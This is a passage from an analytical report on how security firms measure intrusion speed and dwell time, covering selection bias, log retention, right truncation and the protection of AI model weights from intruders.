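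Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) describes the fastest quarter of intrusions in Unit 42's data as four times faster than in 2024. The change looks much smaller in Unit 42's report when measured by the share of intrusions that reached exfiltration in under an hour, which rose from 19% to 22%. The median time to exfiltration in 2025 was still two days.

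These numbers are compatible because few intrusions fall near the quartile. In 2024, 19% took less than 60 minutes and 25% took 285 minutes or less, so only 6% fell in between. With so few cases in that range, a small increase in quick intrusions can lower the quartile a lot. The drop from 285 minutes to 72 means that the share of intrusions finished within 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points from the year before. Some of that rise could be chance, because even if Unit 42 had timed the theft in 750 cases each year, random variation would often move the share under an hour by two percentage points.

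Individual cases can be faster still. A CrowdStrike infographic reports that a criminal group it calls CHATTY SPIDER tried to exfiltrate data four minutes after gaining access. CrowdStrike's press release goes further, saying that exfiltration began within four minutes. Another group, SNARKY SPIDER, took over an employee's account and stole data from online business software in under five minutes.

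CrowdStrike notes that this second theft needed no lateral movement because the account already had access to the data. The theft therefore does not count towards the average breakout time. An AI developer would face the same problem if an ordinary researcher's account could download the weights. An intruder would only need that account's password, and defenders could not rely on catching them as they moved from one machine to another.

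Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and pass their access to another group, which then carries out the ransomware attack or other crime. Mandiant's shortest interval is the time between initial access and this hand-off. According to Kutscher, the median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Handoffs became over a thousand times faster in three years because the process changed. The first group now often installs the second group's malware, or a hidden connection for it, during the original break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this avoids the sale of access on underground forums. The 22-second figure measures when the second group could start, but its members may not start working until much later.

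The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. But an alert about a minor piece of malware may now be the only warning before a much more serious attack. Kutscher recommends treating such alerts as signs that a second intrusion is about to begin.

### Automated attacks in the 2026 figures

CrowdStrike's threat hunting reports used to count only hands-on-keyboard intrusions, in which a person enters commands in the victim's network. The August 2026 edition, which covers the year to June 2026, also counts automated attacks because intruders increasingly combine the two. In one campaign, a criminal group's malware used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of software packages. These stole more credentials, which the malware used to spread further without human direction. The group compromised more than 300 packages in one day.

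The new method makes the report's main trend hard to interpret. Intrusions rose by about 4%, after rising 27% the year before, and CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to intruders investing in fewer, more complex campaigns. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) points out that the latest count includes attacks that earlier editions left out. If CrowdStrike compared the new count with an old one that excluded them, and automated attacks make up a tenth of the new total, then hands-on intrusions fell by about 6%. If it recounted the earlier year by the new method, the 4% rise is a fair comparison.

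This does not affect the 29-minute average, which CrowdStrike published six months earlier in a different report, but it could affect later averages. Malware that spreads by itself can reach a second machine in seconds. If a fifth of the cases in a future average were automated attacks that took one minute each, and people still took 29 minutes, the average would fall to about 23 minutes. CrowdStrike could then announce another record even though human intruders were no faster. To keep its breakout times comparable, it would need to publish separate averages for automated and human attacks.

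### Is AI making intruders faster?

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks attribute the acceleration in 2025 to AI. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of intruders, said AI is "compressing the time between intent and execution". Palo Alto Networks lists the 72-minute figure under a heading about AI compressing the attack timeline.

CrowdStrike and Unit 42 both give examples of intruders who used AI. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group whose AI-generated scripts helped it steal credentials faster and erase evidence. In a ransomware case, Unit 42 recovered scripts with unusually thorough comments and many variants of the same template, which suggested to its investigators that AI had helped write them. These scripts ran across hundreds of systems and probably saved the gang a lot of work.

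But neither company's announcement compares the speed of intruders who used AI with that of intruders who did not. CrowdStrike reports that attacks by groups that use AI rose by 89%, which measures the number of attacks, not how long they took. Unit 42 cites a simulated AI-assisted attack that reached exfiltration in 25 minutes, but a simulation cannot show what caused the change in real cases.

Mandiant and Sophos are more sceptical about AI's role. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, though he says in the same post that intruders are using AI to speed up attacks. Sophos goes further, reporting that its responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker all year, a deepfake video sent over social media. The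 recipient reported it before it led to an intrusion.

The lack of verified cases is weak evidence, because an intruder who asks a chatbot for a script on their own computer leaves no trace of the conversation in the victim's network. Unit 42 makes this point about its own investigations, and Sophos concedes that it is almost impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. Sophos has more telling evidence from intruders who reached the directory server much sooner than before with largely the same tools and techniques. AI may have helped them use those tools faster, but practice and ready-made scripts could have done the same.

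The timing also counts against AI as the main explanation for the long fall in breakout time. The average for criminals fell by a factor of seven, from 9 hours 42 minutes in 2018 to 84 minutes in the year to June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then to 2025, an equally long period, it fell by a factor of three. However, the average shortened by 40% in 2025, compared with about 20% a year between the year to June 2022 and 2024. AI could well have contributed to the faster drop in 2025, although a single year is little evidence.

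Two other changes would have the same effect. Intruders increasingly log in with stolen credentials, so they can skip some of the work that breakout used to involve. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. Gangs that steal data without encrypting it also have fewer steps, and Unit 42 found that the share of extortion cases involving encryption fell from 92% in 2024 to 78% in 2025.

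Better defence can also shorten the average, because slow intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine are left out of the breakout data. In the modelled caseload for the year to June 2022, the average breakout time was 84 minutes. If defenders had stopped every intruder who had not moved to another machine within an hour, the remaining 57% would have averaged 30 minutes, almost exactly the 2025 figure, without having become any faster. Defenders will not have stopped every slow intruder, so this probably accounts for only part of the fall.

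There is less evidence of any kind for state groups. Unit 42 writes that signs of large-scale AI use by these groups remain limited. Its clearest example is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and that Unit 42 attributes to a Russian state group. LAMEHUG queried a language model for commands to run on the victim's machine, which replaced some of a human operator's work. CrowdStrike adds that the group used LAMEHUG to automate exploring the victim's systems and collecting documents.

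These accounts of 2025 are already a poor guide to what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can do for intruders. Sophos mentioned two tools, HexStrike-AI and Villager, in which AI directs existing hacking software, and expected automated attacks to be the main development to watch in 2026.

CrowdStrike's August 2026 report shows more use of AI, but mostly to help human intruders. The most common use was generating malicious code or commands, often after the intruder had gained access. CrowdStrike writes that AI may increase the number of known flaws, but that what intruders do once inside remains "largely unchanged".

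CrowdStrike writes in the report that AI agents trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate that humans do, but its press release gives 2.5 times as the rate at which the agents' leads are *growing* relative to humans', which is a different claim. Neither version shows how many intrusions AI agents carried out, because a lead is only a signal that may deserve a closer look. An employee's own coding agent could presumably trigger one by doing something unusual. CrowdStrike handles 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or one for every 140,000 leads.

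An intruder who wants model weights would gain little from a shorter breakout time, because finding the weights and getting access to them is likely to take much longer than half an hour. AI could help more with that search. Unit 42 warns that an intruder with stolen credentials can ask the victim's own AI assistant for administrators' guides and network maps, and it investigated a case in which an insider used such an assistant to research internal systems before an attack. In the earlier fictional example, the intruder broke in on Monday morning and reached the storage system on Wednesday afternoon. With an assistant that could explain where the weights were and who had access to them, the intruder might have got there on Monday, which would have left the defenders one and a half days before the copying began instead of three and a half.

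## How does a case file become a statistic?

Investigators first give each intrusion a start date and a detection date. The security firm then decides whether to count the case in its yearly figures, and combines it with hundreds of others. Each step can introduce an error, and the most likely errors make intrusions look shorter than they were.

In a fictional intrusion, a spy logs in to a company's VPN gateway with a stolen password on day 0. On day 300, the police tell the company that it has an intruder, and on day 310 investigators start collecting evidence. The true dwell time is 300 days.

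### Dating the intruder's arrival

Investigators copy the disks of the affected machines and gather logs, the records that computers and network devices keep of logins, connections and other activity. They then look for the earliest trace of the intruder. The intrusion began no later than the date of that trace, but it may have begun earlier, because the intruder may have left no trace at first or the trace may have since disappeared.

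Many systems delete old log entries to save space. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period. If the company in the example follows that standard, its oldest entry on day 310 dates from day 220. Investigators who had only the logs would find a dwell time of at most 80 days. Had they started on day 300, they could have found up to 90, because every day of delay destroys another day of evidence. If *D* is the true dwell time, *R* the retention period and *c* the delay between detection and collection, then

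recorded dwell time ≤ min(*D*, *R* − *c*)

The limit applies only if the logs are the sole evidence. Malware on a disk may carry a creation date, and an EDR vendor may hold older records on its own servers. Investigators must have had some such evidence in the BRICKSTORM espionage campaign, for which Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days. But Mandiant has also seen intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files. Sophos points out that clearing a Windows log creates a new entry recording that it was cleared. This entry proves that the intruder was there by then, but it may be the oldest one left.

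Sophos found logs missing in 47% of its 2024 cases. The share was 66% in incident response cases and 39% in managed detection and response cases, where the service had already been collecting records. The logs were simply unavailable in 20% of cases, intruders had cleared them in 17%, and the victim had not kept them long enough in 7%.

Retention problems doubled in the following year's cases. Sophos attributes this largely to firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. In the example, a firewall with the seven-day setting would have no entries from before day 303, three days after the police called. Intruders often come in through such devices, so the logs that would show when they entered can be the ones kept for the shortest time.

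When a log is missing, investigators may still have other evidence of when the intrusion began. *It's Oh So Quiet (?)*, a Sophos report by Shier and Gunn (2024), says that Sophos could not establish how the intruder got in for 15 of its 154 cases from 2023, mostly because records were missing. Only seven of the 154 cases lack a dwell time, so at least eight have one even though the method of entry was unknown.

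Lost logs have little effect on a median of a few days, but they can greatly reduce a mean. If every victim in the earlier list of nine invented intrusions had kept only 90 days of logs, the two longest recorded dwell times would have fallen from 120 and 410 days to 90. The median would still be 9 days, but the mean would fall from 66 days to 27.

Limited data retention affects espionage figures more because the intrusions last longer. Mandiant's median for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, so in at least half of those cases investigators found evidence older than the standard retention period. The true median for those cases is probably longer. The median for North Korean IT workers was also 122 days, but it is likely to be more accurate because an employer knows the day it gave a new contractor an account.

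Logs are missing in more incident response (IR) cases than managed detection and response (MDR) cases, so the recorded IR dwell times probably underestimate the true values by more. Monitoring may therefore shorten dwell time by more than the difference between Sophos' medians.

Even with complete logs, investigators may have to choose between two starting points. Sophos notes that criminals may steal a password long before anyone uses it. In other cases, one group breaks in and another takes over weeks later. Shier and Gunn report that Sophos attributed a rise in dwell time in 2021 to the emergence of brokers who sell access, which put a gap between the first compromise and the attack. Kutscher defines dwell time as the number of days "an attacker is present", which leaves unclear whether the first group's days count. About a tenth of Mandiant's 2025 cases with a known method of entry began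 with access that another group had already gained.

In one of Sophos' 2022 cases, somebody had compromised the victim's directory server 208 days before the other traces of the breach. A dwell time based on the later traces is about seven months too short if the same intruder was responsible for both. Otherwise, adding the 208 days would join two unrelated intrusions and make the dwell time far too long. Investigators can overstate dwell time this way only when they have old evidence, which they usually lack.

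### Choosing the detection date

Suppose that in the fictional intrusion, security software also raised an alert on a server on day 60, and nobody read it. On day 210, an analyst responded to a second alert by deleting some malware from the server and closed the ticket as a routine infection. The company now has three possible detection dates. The last column shows the result if the investigators have no evidence from before the first alert and use the date of that alert as the start date.

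| Detection date | Dwell time from the true start | Dwell time from the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| First alert (day 60) | 60 days | 0 days |
| First alert acted on (day 210) | 210 days | 150 days |
| Outside notification (day 300) | 300 days | 240 days |

One intrusion can thus have a dwell time of anything from 0 to 300 days. The choice of detection date also determines whether the case counts as found by the company itself (day 210) or by the police (day 300).

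Kutscher counts a case as internal detection when an organisation "independently discovers it has been compromised", for example through an alert from its own security software. The unread alert on day 60 presumably fails that test. Day 210 is harder to classify, because the analyst found malware but did not realise that a spy was in the network. Kutscher also says victims in this group "detected evidence of malicious activity internally", which day 210 would satisfy. Two careful investigators could therefore reach answers 90 days apart.

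For an AI developer, the most important date is when someone understood the intrusion, because the intruder can still reach the model weights after the company deletes one piece of malware and closes the ticket. An incident response firm that counts the first alert as detection makes its customers look better protected than they are.

### Deciding which cases count

Of the four firms, Sophos describes its selection in the most detail. For the 2026 report, its staff recorded each investigation in a standard form with 52 fields and asked the people who had led the cases about anything unclear. They set aside cases that remained unclear or whose publication might expose or harm a client. They then used the timeline of each remaining case to establish when the intruder got in, when data left and how long the intrusion lasted. The report kept 661 cases.

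Sophos does not report how many cases it set aside, and those cases are unlikely to be typical. An intrusion is hardest to reconstruct when it is old, the intruder was careful and the logs are gone, all of which are common in long espionage cases. Confidentiality could also make Sophos more likely to set aside espionage cases, since a client spied on by a foreign government may be easier to recognise than one of dozens of small manufacturers with ransomware.

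Sophos also checks that no single client's data "skews the aggregate inappropriately". This is sensible if one client had twenty similar incidents, but applied to a single very long intrusion, it would remove the kind of case that an AI developer most needs to know about. Sophos did not discard such a case in 2022, when one intrusion had lasted 955 days. Shier and Gunn call that dwell time legitimate and show the figures with and without it. Including the case raises the mean from 31 days to 37 and leaves the median at 10.

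### Combining the cases

Shier and Gunn also give the spread behind three of Sophos' yearly medians, all from incident response cases. The 2022 row leaves out the 955-day intrusion.

| Year | Cases with a dwell time | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 144 | 13 days | 42 days | 60 days | 411 days |
| 2022 | 148 | 10 days | 31 days | 58 days | 345 days |
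| 2023 | 147 | 6 days | 18 days | 33 days | 289 days |

The mean was about three times the median in every year. In a log-normal distribution, that ratio corresponds to σ = 1.5, which is lower than the σ = 2 assumed in the earlier calculations for Mandiant. Mandiant's spread is plausibly wider because it handles more espionage cases, and its own figures support this.

| Dwell time | Share of Mandiant's cases, 2018 | Share of Mandiant's cases, 2025 |
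|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15% | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16% | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36% | 26.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13% | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 18% | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 1% | 0.2% |

A single log-normal distribution with a median of 14 days and a σ slightly above 2 fits both the share of intrusions in 2025 that lasted more than six months and the share that lasted more than a year. If no intrusion lasted more than ten years, the mean must be between about 45 and 190 days. With σ = 2, the distribution has a mean of about 103 days, well within that range. The earlier model, which gave espionage cases their own median of 122 days, had a mean of about 200 days, slightly above the range.

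These shares are more useful than the median to anyone worried about spies. Nearly one in eight of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted more than six months, down from one in three in 2018.

Kutscher gives the sample size only in hours of work, which doesn't help us judge how far chance could have moved the median. But the percentages give a minimum number of cases. The smallest industry in Kutscher's breakdown made up 0.2% of investigations after rounding. That must be at least one case, so there were more than 400 in all. The smallest total for which all 17 industry shares and all six dwell-time shares correspond to whole numbers of cases is 412, although a larger one might also fit.

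If Mandiant's 412 cases were a random sample of similar intrusions, the 95% margin of error around the median of 14 days would run from about 10 days to about 19. The rise from 11 days in 2024 could therefore be chance. The growing share of espionage cases is still a good explanation for the rise, but there may be less to explain than the attention to it suggests. Sophos' figures for 2023 show how much small samples can vary. The median was 10 days in the first quarter, then 7, 5 and 8, with fewer than 40 cases in a typical quarter. The fall in Mandiant's median from 416 days to 14 is far too large to be chance.

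Comparing two years also requires the same definitions in both. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time after an outside notification was 25 days in 2025, "a significant increase" from 11 days in 2024. But the comparable figure for 2024 is the 26 days in Mandiant's previous edition. The 11-day figure probably includes victims who heard from the intruders themselves, while the 25- and 26-day figures leave them out. Intruders did announce themselves later in 2025, after a median of 7 days instead of 5, which helps explain how the overall median could rise.

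### What each firm discloses

| Firm | Number of cases | Which cases count | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 661 | Those that staff could clarify and safely publish | Redacted data for individual cases |
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | 500,000 hours of work, probably 412 cases | "Targeted attack activity" investigated in 2025 | Shares in six bands of dwell time |
| Unit 42 | More than 750 | Major incidents in which the client's team asked for help | Fastest quarter, median and share under an hour |
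| CrowdStrike | None in its method note | Threat hunters' findings from July 2025 to June 2026 | Average and fastest case, for 2025 breakout times |

Sophos' data can be checked most closely, because anyone can download the redacted cases, separate ransomware from the rest and recalculate the medians. Mandiant's dwell-time bands are the next most useful, because they show how many intrusions were very long.

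Unit 42's three figures describe the fast end of its caseload well. They reveal little about slow thefts, because the median could be two days whether hardly any intrusions lasted months or a great many did. Its total of more than 750 cases is also larger than the sample behind any figure for time to exfiltration, because investigators can time a theft only if one occurred and they found evidence of it. Such evidence is often missing. In 42% of Sophos' 2023 cases, investigators could not determine whether any data had left the network, largely because the victim's logs were missing or the intruder had erased them.

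CrowdStrike discloses the least. According to the method note for its August 2026 report, the first to count automated attacks, all the information comes from "proprietary threat intelligence", and a statistic may cover the whole year or only part of it. Readers therefore can't tell from the note whether a striking number describes twelve months or a few unusual weeks.

### The firms' commercial interest

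All four firms sell protection against the intrusions they count. On its web page for the 2026 report, CrowdStrike presents its findings and then promotes its Falcon software as a way to close the "speed gap" between attackers and defenders. Sophos urges companies to leave defense to experts, and concedes that this "may sound self-serving" from a security vendor.

A security firm's commercial interest can favor short or long times, depending on what it sells. Short breakout times help sell software that responds automatically, long dwell times help sell threat hunting, and short dwell times among monitored customers help sell monitoring. Because a firm can use almost any honest result, its marketing is more likely to influence which number it headlines than which date an investigator enters in a case file. CrowdStrike's 27-second record and Unit 42's fastest quarter both accurately describe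 fast intruders, and both make better advertising than a median would.

MDR figures involve a more direct conflict of interest, because the provider is responsible for detecting the intruder and its own staff help establish when that happened. Using the time of the first alert, instead of the time an analyst understood it, would make the service look faster. There is no evidence that Sophos does this, but its description of its method does not include a rule for setting the detection date.

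The firms can reply that nobody else holds comparable data. A response firm has reconstructed hundreds of intrusions from disks and logs that outsiders never see, while a victim knows about its own. IBM's survey also covers hundreds of breaches, but it relies on what people remember in interviews. This is a good reason to use the firms' figures, but not to accept them unchecked. Sophos has shown that a firm can publish case data without naming its clients, though outsiders can still check only the arithmetic. To check a start date, they would need the victim's logs, which stay confidential if they still exist.

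## Which intrusions never appear in the figures?

A security firm can count an intrusion only if somebody detected it and then involved the firm. This creates a selection effect, because some intrusions are more likely than others to enter the data. For intrusions as a whole, including the missing cases would push the published median up in some cases and down in others. For espionage, nearly all of the missing cases would push it up, so the true figure is probably well above Mandiant's median of 122 days.

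### Why an intrusion may be missing

An intrusion can be missing from an incident response firm's figures because nobody detected it, because the victim or a government handled it alone, because the firm had to keep it secret, or because the victim was never likely to hire that firm. This table compares the published median with the median for all intrusions.

| Missing intrusions | Effect on the published median |
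|---|---|
| Nobody detected them | Lowers it |
| The victim's own staff handled them | Mostly raises it |
| A government handled them | Probably lowers it |
| The firm had to keep them secret | Probably lowers it a little |
| The victim was outside the firm's clientele | Could do either |

Some undetected intrusions are still under way, while in others the intruder has already finished and left. Sophos reports that thieves often enter a network quietly, copy data and leave without making contact. In 84% of its data exfiltration cases, nobody established who the thieves were, although the victims did find out about the theft. Criminals often publish what they stole, as happened in 49% of the ransomware cases where Sophos confirmed a theft. This gives victims another chance to discover the theft, but spies have no reason to publish what they take.

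Companies with their own security teams stop many intrusions without outside help. If an analyst isolates a laptop an hour after an intruder logs in, the company has no reason to hire investigators, so the incident response data don't include that very short case. But a large company with a capable team may also investigate a year-long espionage case by itself. The biggest AI developers are such companies, so an intrusion at one of them may never appear in a security firm's figures.

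Governments investigate intrusions into their own networks, where the intruder is often a spy, and may take over cases at companies that matter to national security. These intrusions probably last longer than average.

Even when a firm investigates an intrusion, the client or an intelligence agency may not let it include the case in its figures. A few such omissions barely affect the overall median dwell time but could greatly change the median for espionage. Suppose Mandiant's 2025 figures came from 412 cases, of which 66 (16%) were espionage, and that secrecy kept out another 20 espionage cases that had all lasted more than a year. If dwell times are log-normal with σ = 2, including those 20 would raise the overall median from 14 days to about 16 and the espionage median from 122 days to about 280.

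Sophos' figures also depend on which clients it serves. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees supplied 84% of its latest 661 cases, and those with 250 or fewer supplied 56%, so only about 106 cases came from larger organisations. Manufacturers were the most common clients, with about 20% of cases, while the information technology sector supplied 7%, or about 46. Small manufacturers probably attract more criminals than spies, which lowers the median, but they also tend to have weaker monitoring, which raises it. The cases come from 70 countries and other places, but not from mainland China or Russia, so they probably include few intrusions by Western intelligence agencies.

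### Right truncation

Intrusions that are still undetected when researchers collect their data never appear in the figures, an omission called **right truncation**. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates the same problem in medicine, using data on people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that data only if they died within five days. Patients who had fallen ill recently therefore seemed to die unusually fast, even if the disease was killing no faster than before.

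For intrusions, let *s* be the time an intrusion began, *T* its dwell time and *C* the time of data collection. The intrusion can be in the data only if *T* ≤ *C* − *s*. Among the intrusions in the data that began at *s*, the share with a dwell time of at most *t* is therefore

P(*T* ≤ *t* | *T* ≤ *C* − *s*) = *F*(*t*) / *F*(*C* − *s*)  for *t* ≤ *C* − *s*

where *F*(*t*) is the true share of intrusions that somebody detects within *t* days. The denominator cannot exceed 1, so the observed share is never smaller than the true one, and detection looks faster than it is. Suppose the true median for espionage is 122 days, with σ = 2, and consider the spies who broke in exactly six months before the data collection. Defenders would have detected 58% of them by then, and the median dwell time of those detected would be only 40 days.

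Yearly reports avoid part of this bias because they group intrusions by the year of the investigation. Mandiant's caseload for 2025 is missing long intrusions that began in 2025, but it includes long ones that began in earlier years. If the same number of intrusions begins every year and detection stays the same, the two effects cancel out, and the report gives the right distribution of dwell times for intrusions that somebody eventually detects.

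If intrusions are becoming more common, the figures underrepresent long ones. CrowdStrike's count of intrusions rose by 27% in one recent year. If intrusions had grown at that rate for three years, those discovered today after three years would have begun when only half as many occurred. They would appear in the figures about half as often as they should, relative to short intrusions.

Nothing compensates for intrusions that nobody ever detects. Take 100 invented ones:

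| Kind of intrusion | Number | Day of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 45 | 5 |
| Espionage | 11 | 120 |
| Espionage | 44 | Never |

A security firm that investigated all 56 detected intrusions would correctly report a median dwell time of 5 days. But the median for all 100 intrusions is 120 days, because the 50th and 51st to be detected are both espionage intrusions found on day 120.

Reporting espionage separately from crime would still leave out the undetected intrusions. The firm would report a median of 120 days for espionage, because all 11 of the spies it knows about had that dwell time. But 44 of the 55 spies are never detected, so defenders never catch the typical one. The firm would publish the same two medians whether the number of undetected spies was 0 or 4,000.

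More generally, if defenders eventually detect a share *p* of all intrusions, the true median is the dwell time by which a share 0.5/*p* of the *detected* cases have ended. In the example, *p* is 0.56 and 0.5/*p* is 0.89, so the true median is the 89th percentile of the detected cases, which is 120 days. If *p* is below one half, 0.5/*p* is greater than 1 and the true median does not exist.

This table applies the formula to Mandiant's 2025 cases. It uses the published shares for each band of dwell time and estimates values in between from the log-normal curve.

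| Share of intrusions that somebody eventually detects | True median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 days |
| 90% | About 19 days |
| 80% | About a month |
| 60% | Three to four months |
| Less than 50% | None, because most intrusions stay undetected |

Nobody knows which row is correct. The share of intrusions detected is probably high for ransomware, because the gang needs the victim to notice, and could be low for espionage.

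### When better detection raises the median

A sudden improvement in detection can make dwell times look worse. Suppose 20 spies a year break into the networks of an incident response firm's clients and nobody ever notices them. The firm investigates 60 criminal intrusions a year, each with a dwell time of 5 days, so it reports a median of 5 days.

After five years, a new tool finds all 100 spies at once. Some have been inside for a few weeks and others for nearly five years. The firm now has 160 cases for the year, with a median dwell time of about 365 days. From then on, the tool detects each new spy within 30 days. The firm has 60 criminal cases and 20 espionage cases a year, and the median returns to 5 days.

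Defenders improved most in the year when the median was worst. They caught no spies before that year and all of them afterwards, but the median is 5 days in both periods. Anyone who followed only the median would therefore conclude that defenders had one terrible year and then recovered.

Something similar may have contributed to the recent rise in Mandiant's median. Long cases such as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign would raise the median whether spies had become more common or defenders had become better at finding old intrusions. A firm could help readers tell these explanations apart by publishing the year each intrusion began. After a sudden improvement in detection, the long cases would have start dates spread over several years and detection dates close together.

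### What AIDS researchers did about missing cases

Statisticians developed many of their methods for right-truncated data in the 1980s and early 1990s to estimate the incubation period of AIDS, the time from HIV infection to the disease. Most patients did not know when they had caught the virus, but those who caught it from a blood transfusion often did. The US Centers for Disease Control collected such cases, and *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses 295 of them, all diagnosed between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1984 could be among them only if AIDS developed within about two years, so a simple average would underestimate the incubation period.

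One solution is to start with the longest delays and work backwards. An invented example with three groups shows that this also works for intrusions. Each number is a count of detected intrusions.

| Intrusions began | Detected in first year | Detected in second year | Detected in third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Two years ago | 50 | 30 | Still in the future |
| One year ago | 50 | Still in the future | Still in the future |

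Of the 230 detections so far, 150 (65%) came in the first year. That share is too high because the newer groups have not yet had time to produce slow cases.

Only the intrusions from three years ago show how common third-year detections are. Of that group's 100 detections, 20 came in the third year, so 80% of detections take two years or less. The groups from two and three years ago both show how common second-year detections are. Together they had 160 detections within two years, and 100 of those (62.5%) came in the first year. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so half of the detections come in the first year.

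Seaman and colleagues give the general formula:

*F*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *D*ⱼ / *M*ⱼ)  for *j* from *t* + 1 to *τ*

*τ* is the longest delay the data could contain, and *D*ⱼ is the number of cases with a delay of exactly *j*. *M*ⱼ is the number of cases that had a delay of at most *j* and began early enough for a delay of *j* to appear in the data. Astronomers face a similar problem with objects too faint for their telescopes, and the formula builds on a method that Lynden-Bell published in 1971 for quasars.

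The corrected answer of 50% still describes only intrusions detected within three years. The table would be identical if each group also contained 10 or 1,000 intrusions that stayed hidden for longer. Researchers therefore cannot use the detected cases alone to estimate *F*(*τ*), the share of all intrusions detected within three years. Seaman and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, since the data are equally consistent with *F*(*τ*) being 1 or 0.001. If researchers learned from another source that *F*(*τ*) was 0.2, they could multiply every corrected share by 0.2, and the share of intrusions detected in the first year would fall from 50% to 10% in the example.

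A statistician can try to fill the gap by fitting a curve to the observed delays and extending it. Seaman and colleagues tested this method on data from 304 people who had died with COVID-19 in England by 5 April 2020. On average, they had died 7.1 days after their first symptoms. Gamma curves, a common choice for waiting times, gave means of 19 to 36 days after correction for truncation. Across gamma and log-normal curves, estimates of the share of fatal cases that last more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the raw data.

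The two types of curve were much more alike over the range that the data covered, so a good fit there was little help in choosing between them. Similarly, the log-normal model of Mandiant's caseload fits the intrusions that somebody detected, but that is no evidence that undetected ones follow the same curve. Seaman and colleagues warn that a population may contain a separate group with much longer delays, and spies who never reveal themselves could easily be such a group.

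Correcting for truncation matters most for the longest delays. Overton, Stage, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, corrected for it in data on 65 early COVID-19 cases. The estimated mean incubation period rose by about a third, from 3.49 days to 4.69. The estimated chance of an incubation period longer than 14 days rose more than twelvefold, from 0.06% to 0.75%. A security team that used uncorrected dwell times to decide how long to keep its logs could make a similarly large mistake.

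Ideally, researchers would estimate how many intrusions never come to light by taking a random sample of intrusions at the start and following them forward, as doctors can with people who test positive for a virus. Defenders cannot follow intruders they do not know about, but they can stage an intrusion and see whether anyone notices, or search old records for intrusions that everyone missed.

### Searching old records for missed attacks

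Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched old records for zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it becomes public. Antivirus software usually cannot recognise these attacks when they happen. But Symantec, the antivirus company where the two researchers worked, had recorded since February 2008 which programs consenting customers downloaded, whether harmful or not. The records covered 11 million computers and about 300 million different files, so the researchers could look for past attacks using information that became available only later.

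They started with a list of publicly known flaws and the malware known to exploit each one. They took the malicious files' digital fingerprints from Symantec's antivirus records and looked for them in the download records. If a file had turned up on a customer's computer before the flaw it exploited became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

The search found zero-day attacks on 18 flaws, including 11 with no previously known zero-day attack. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the files had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and for four flaws they had reached only one computer.

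The 312 days run from the first appearance of a malicious file on any customer's computer to the day the flaw became public, so they are not a dwell time. A victim might have downloaded the file on the last of those days, or might have had an intruder for months after the flaw became public. The records also show only that a computer received the file, not that the attack succeeded. The study is still good evidence that an attack method can stay secret for most of a year, which makes long intrusions easier.

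The average probably understates how long the methods stayed secret, because the records can't show an attack beginning before they do. Two of the 18 attacks, including the longest, first appear in the month the records start. The dates in the paper also suggest that this limit mattered. Attacks on flaws that became public in 2008 or 2009 lasted 213 days on average, compared with 544 days for flaws that became public in 2010 or 2011, when the records reached further back. With only 18 attacks, some of that difference could be chance. The same dates give an overall mean of about 360 days, higher than the 312 in the paper.

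Bilge and Dumitras write that the search found only seven of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. It could not detect attacks through websites or malware whose fingerprint changed from one copy to the next. It also missed exploits hidden in documents, including one that intruders used against the security company RSA in 2011. An attack aimed at a handful of organisations might never have touched any of the 11 million computers. State intruders often choose their victims this narrowly, so the study is weakest on the attacks that would matter most to an AI developer.

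Comparing the analysts' list with the search results gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. The search found 7 of the analysts' 31 flaws, or 23%. If it found the same share of all zero-day flaws, its 18 finds imply a total of about 80. The search and the analysts found 42 between them, so they would have missed nearly half.

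This estimate is fragile. The paper's yearly counts for the analysts' list add up to 43, not 31, which would raise the total to about 110. The method also assumes that the search was equally likely to find any flaw, which is doubtful because the search had blind spots. Neither the search nor the analysts could count a flaw that was still secret. But a company could use the same approach on its own network by having two teams search the same records independently. If each team found intruders that the other had missed, there would probably be others that both had missed.

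### Official breach notifications

Breach reports required by law avoid some of the selection bias in security firms' data, because the duty to report is the same whether the victim hired Mandiant, hired a smaller firm or handled everything itself. In Washington State, organisations must notify the attorney general when a breach compromises the personal information of more than 500 residents. The attorney general's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024) counts 279 such notices in the year to 23 July 2024.

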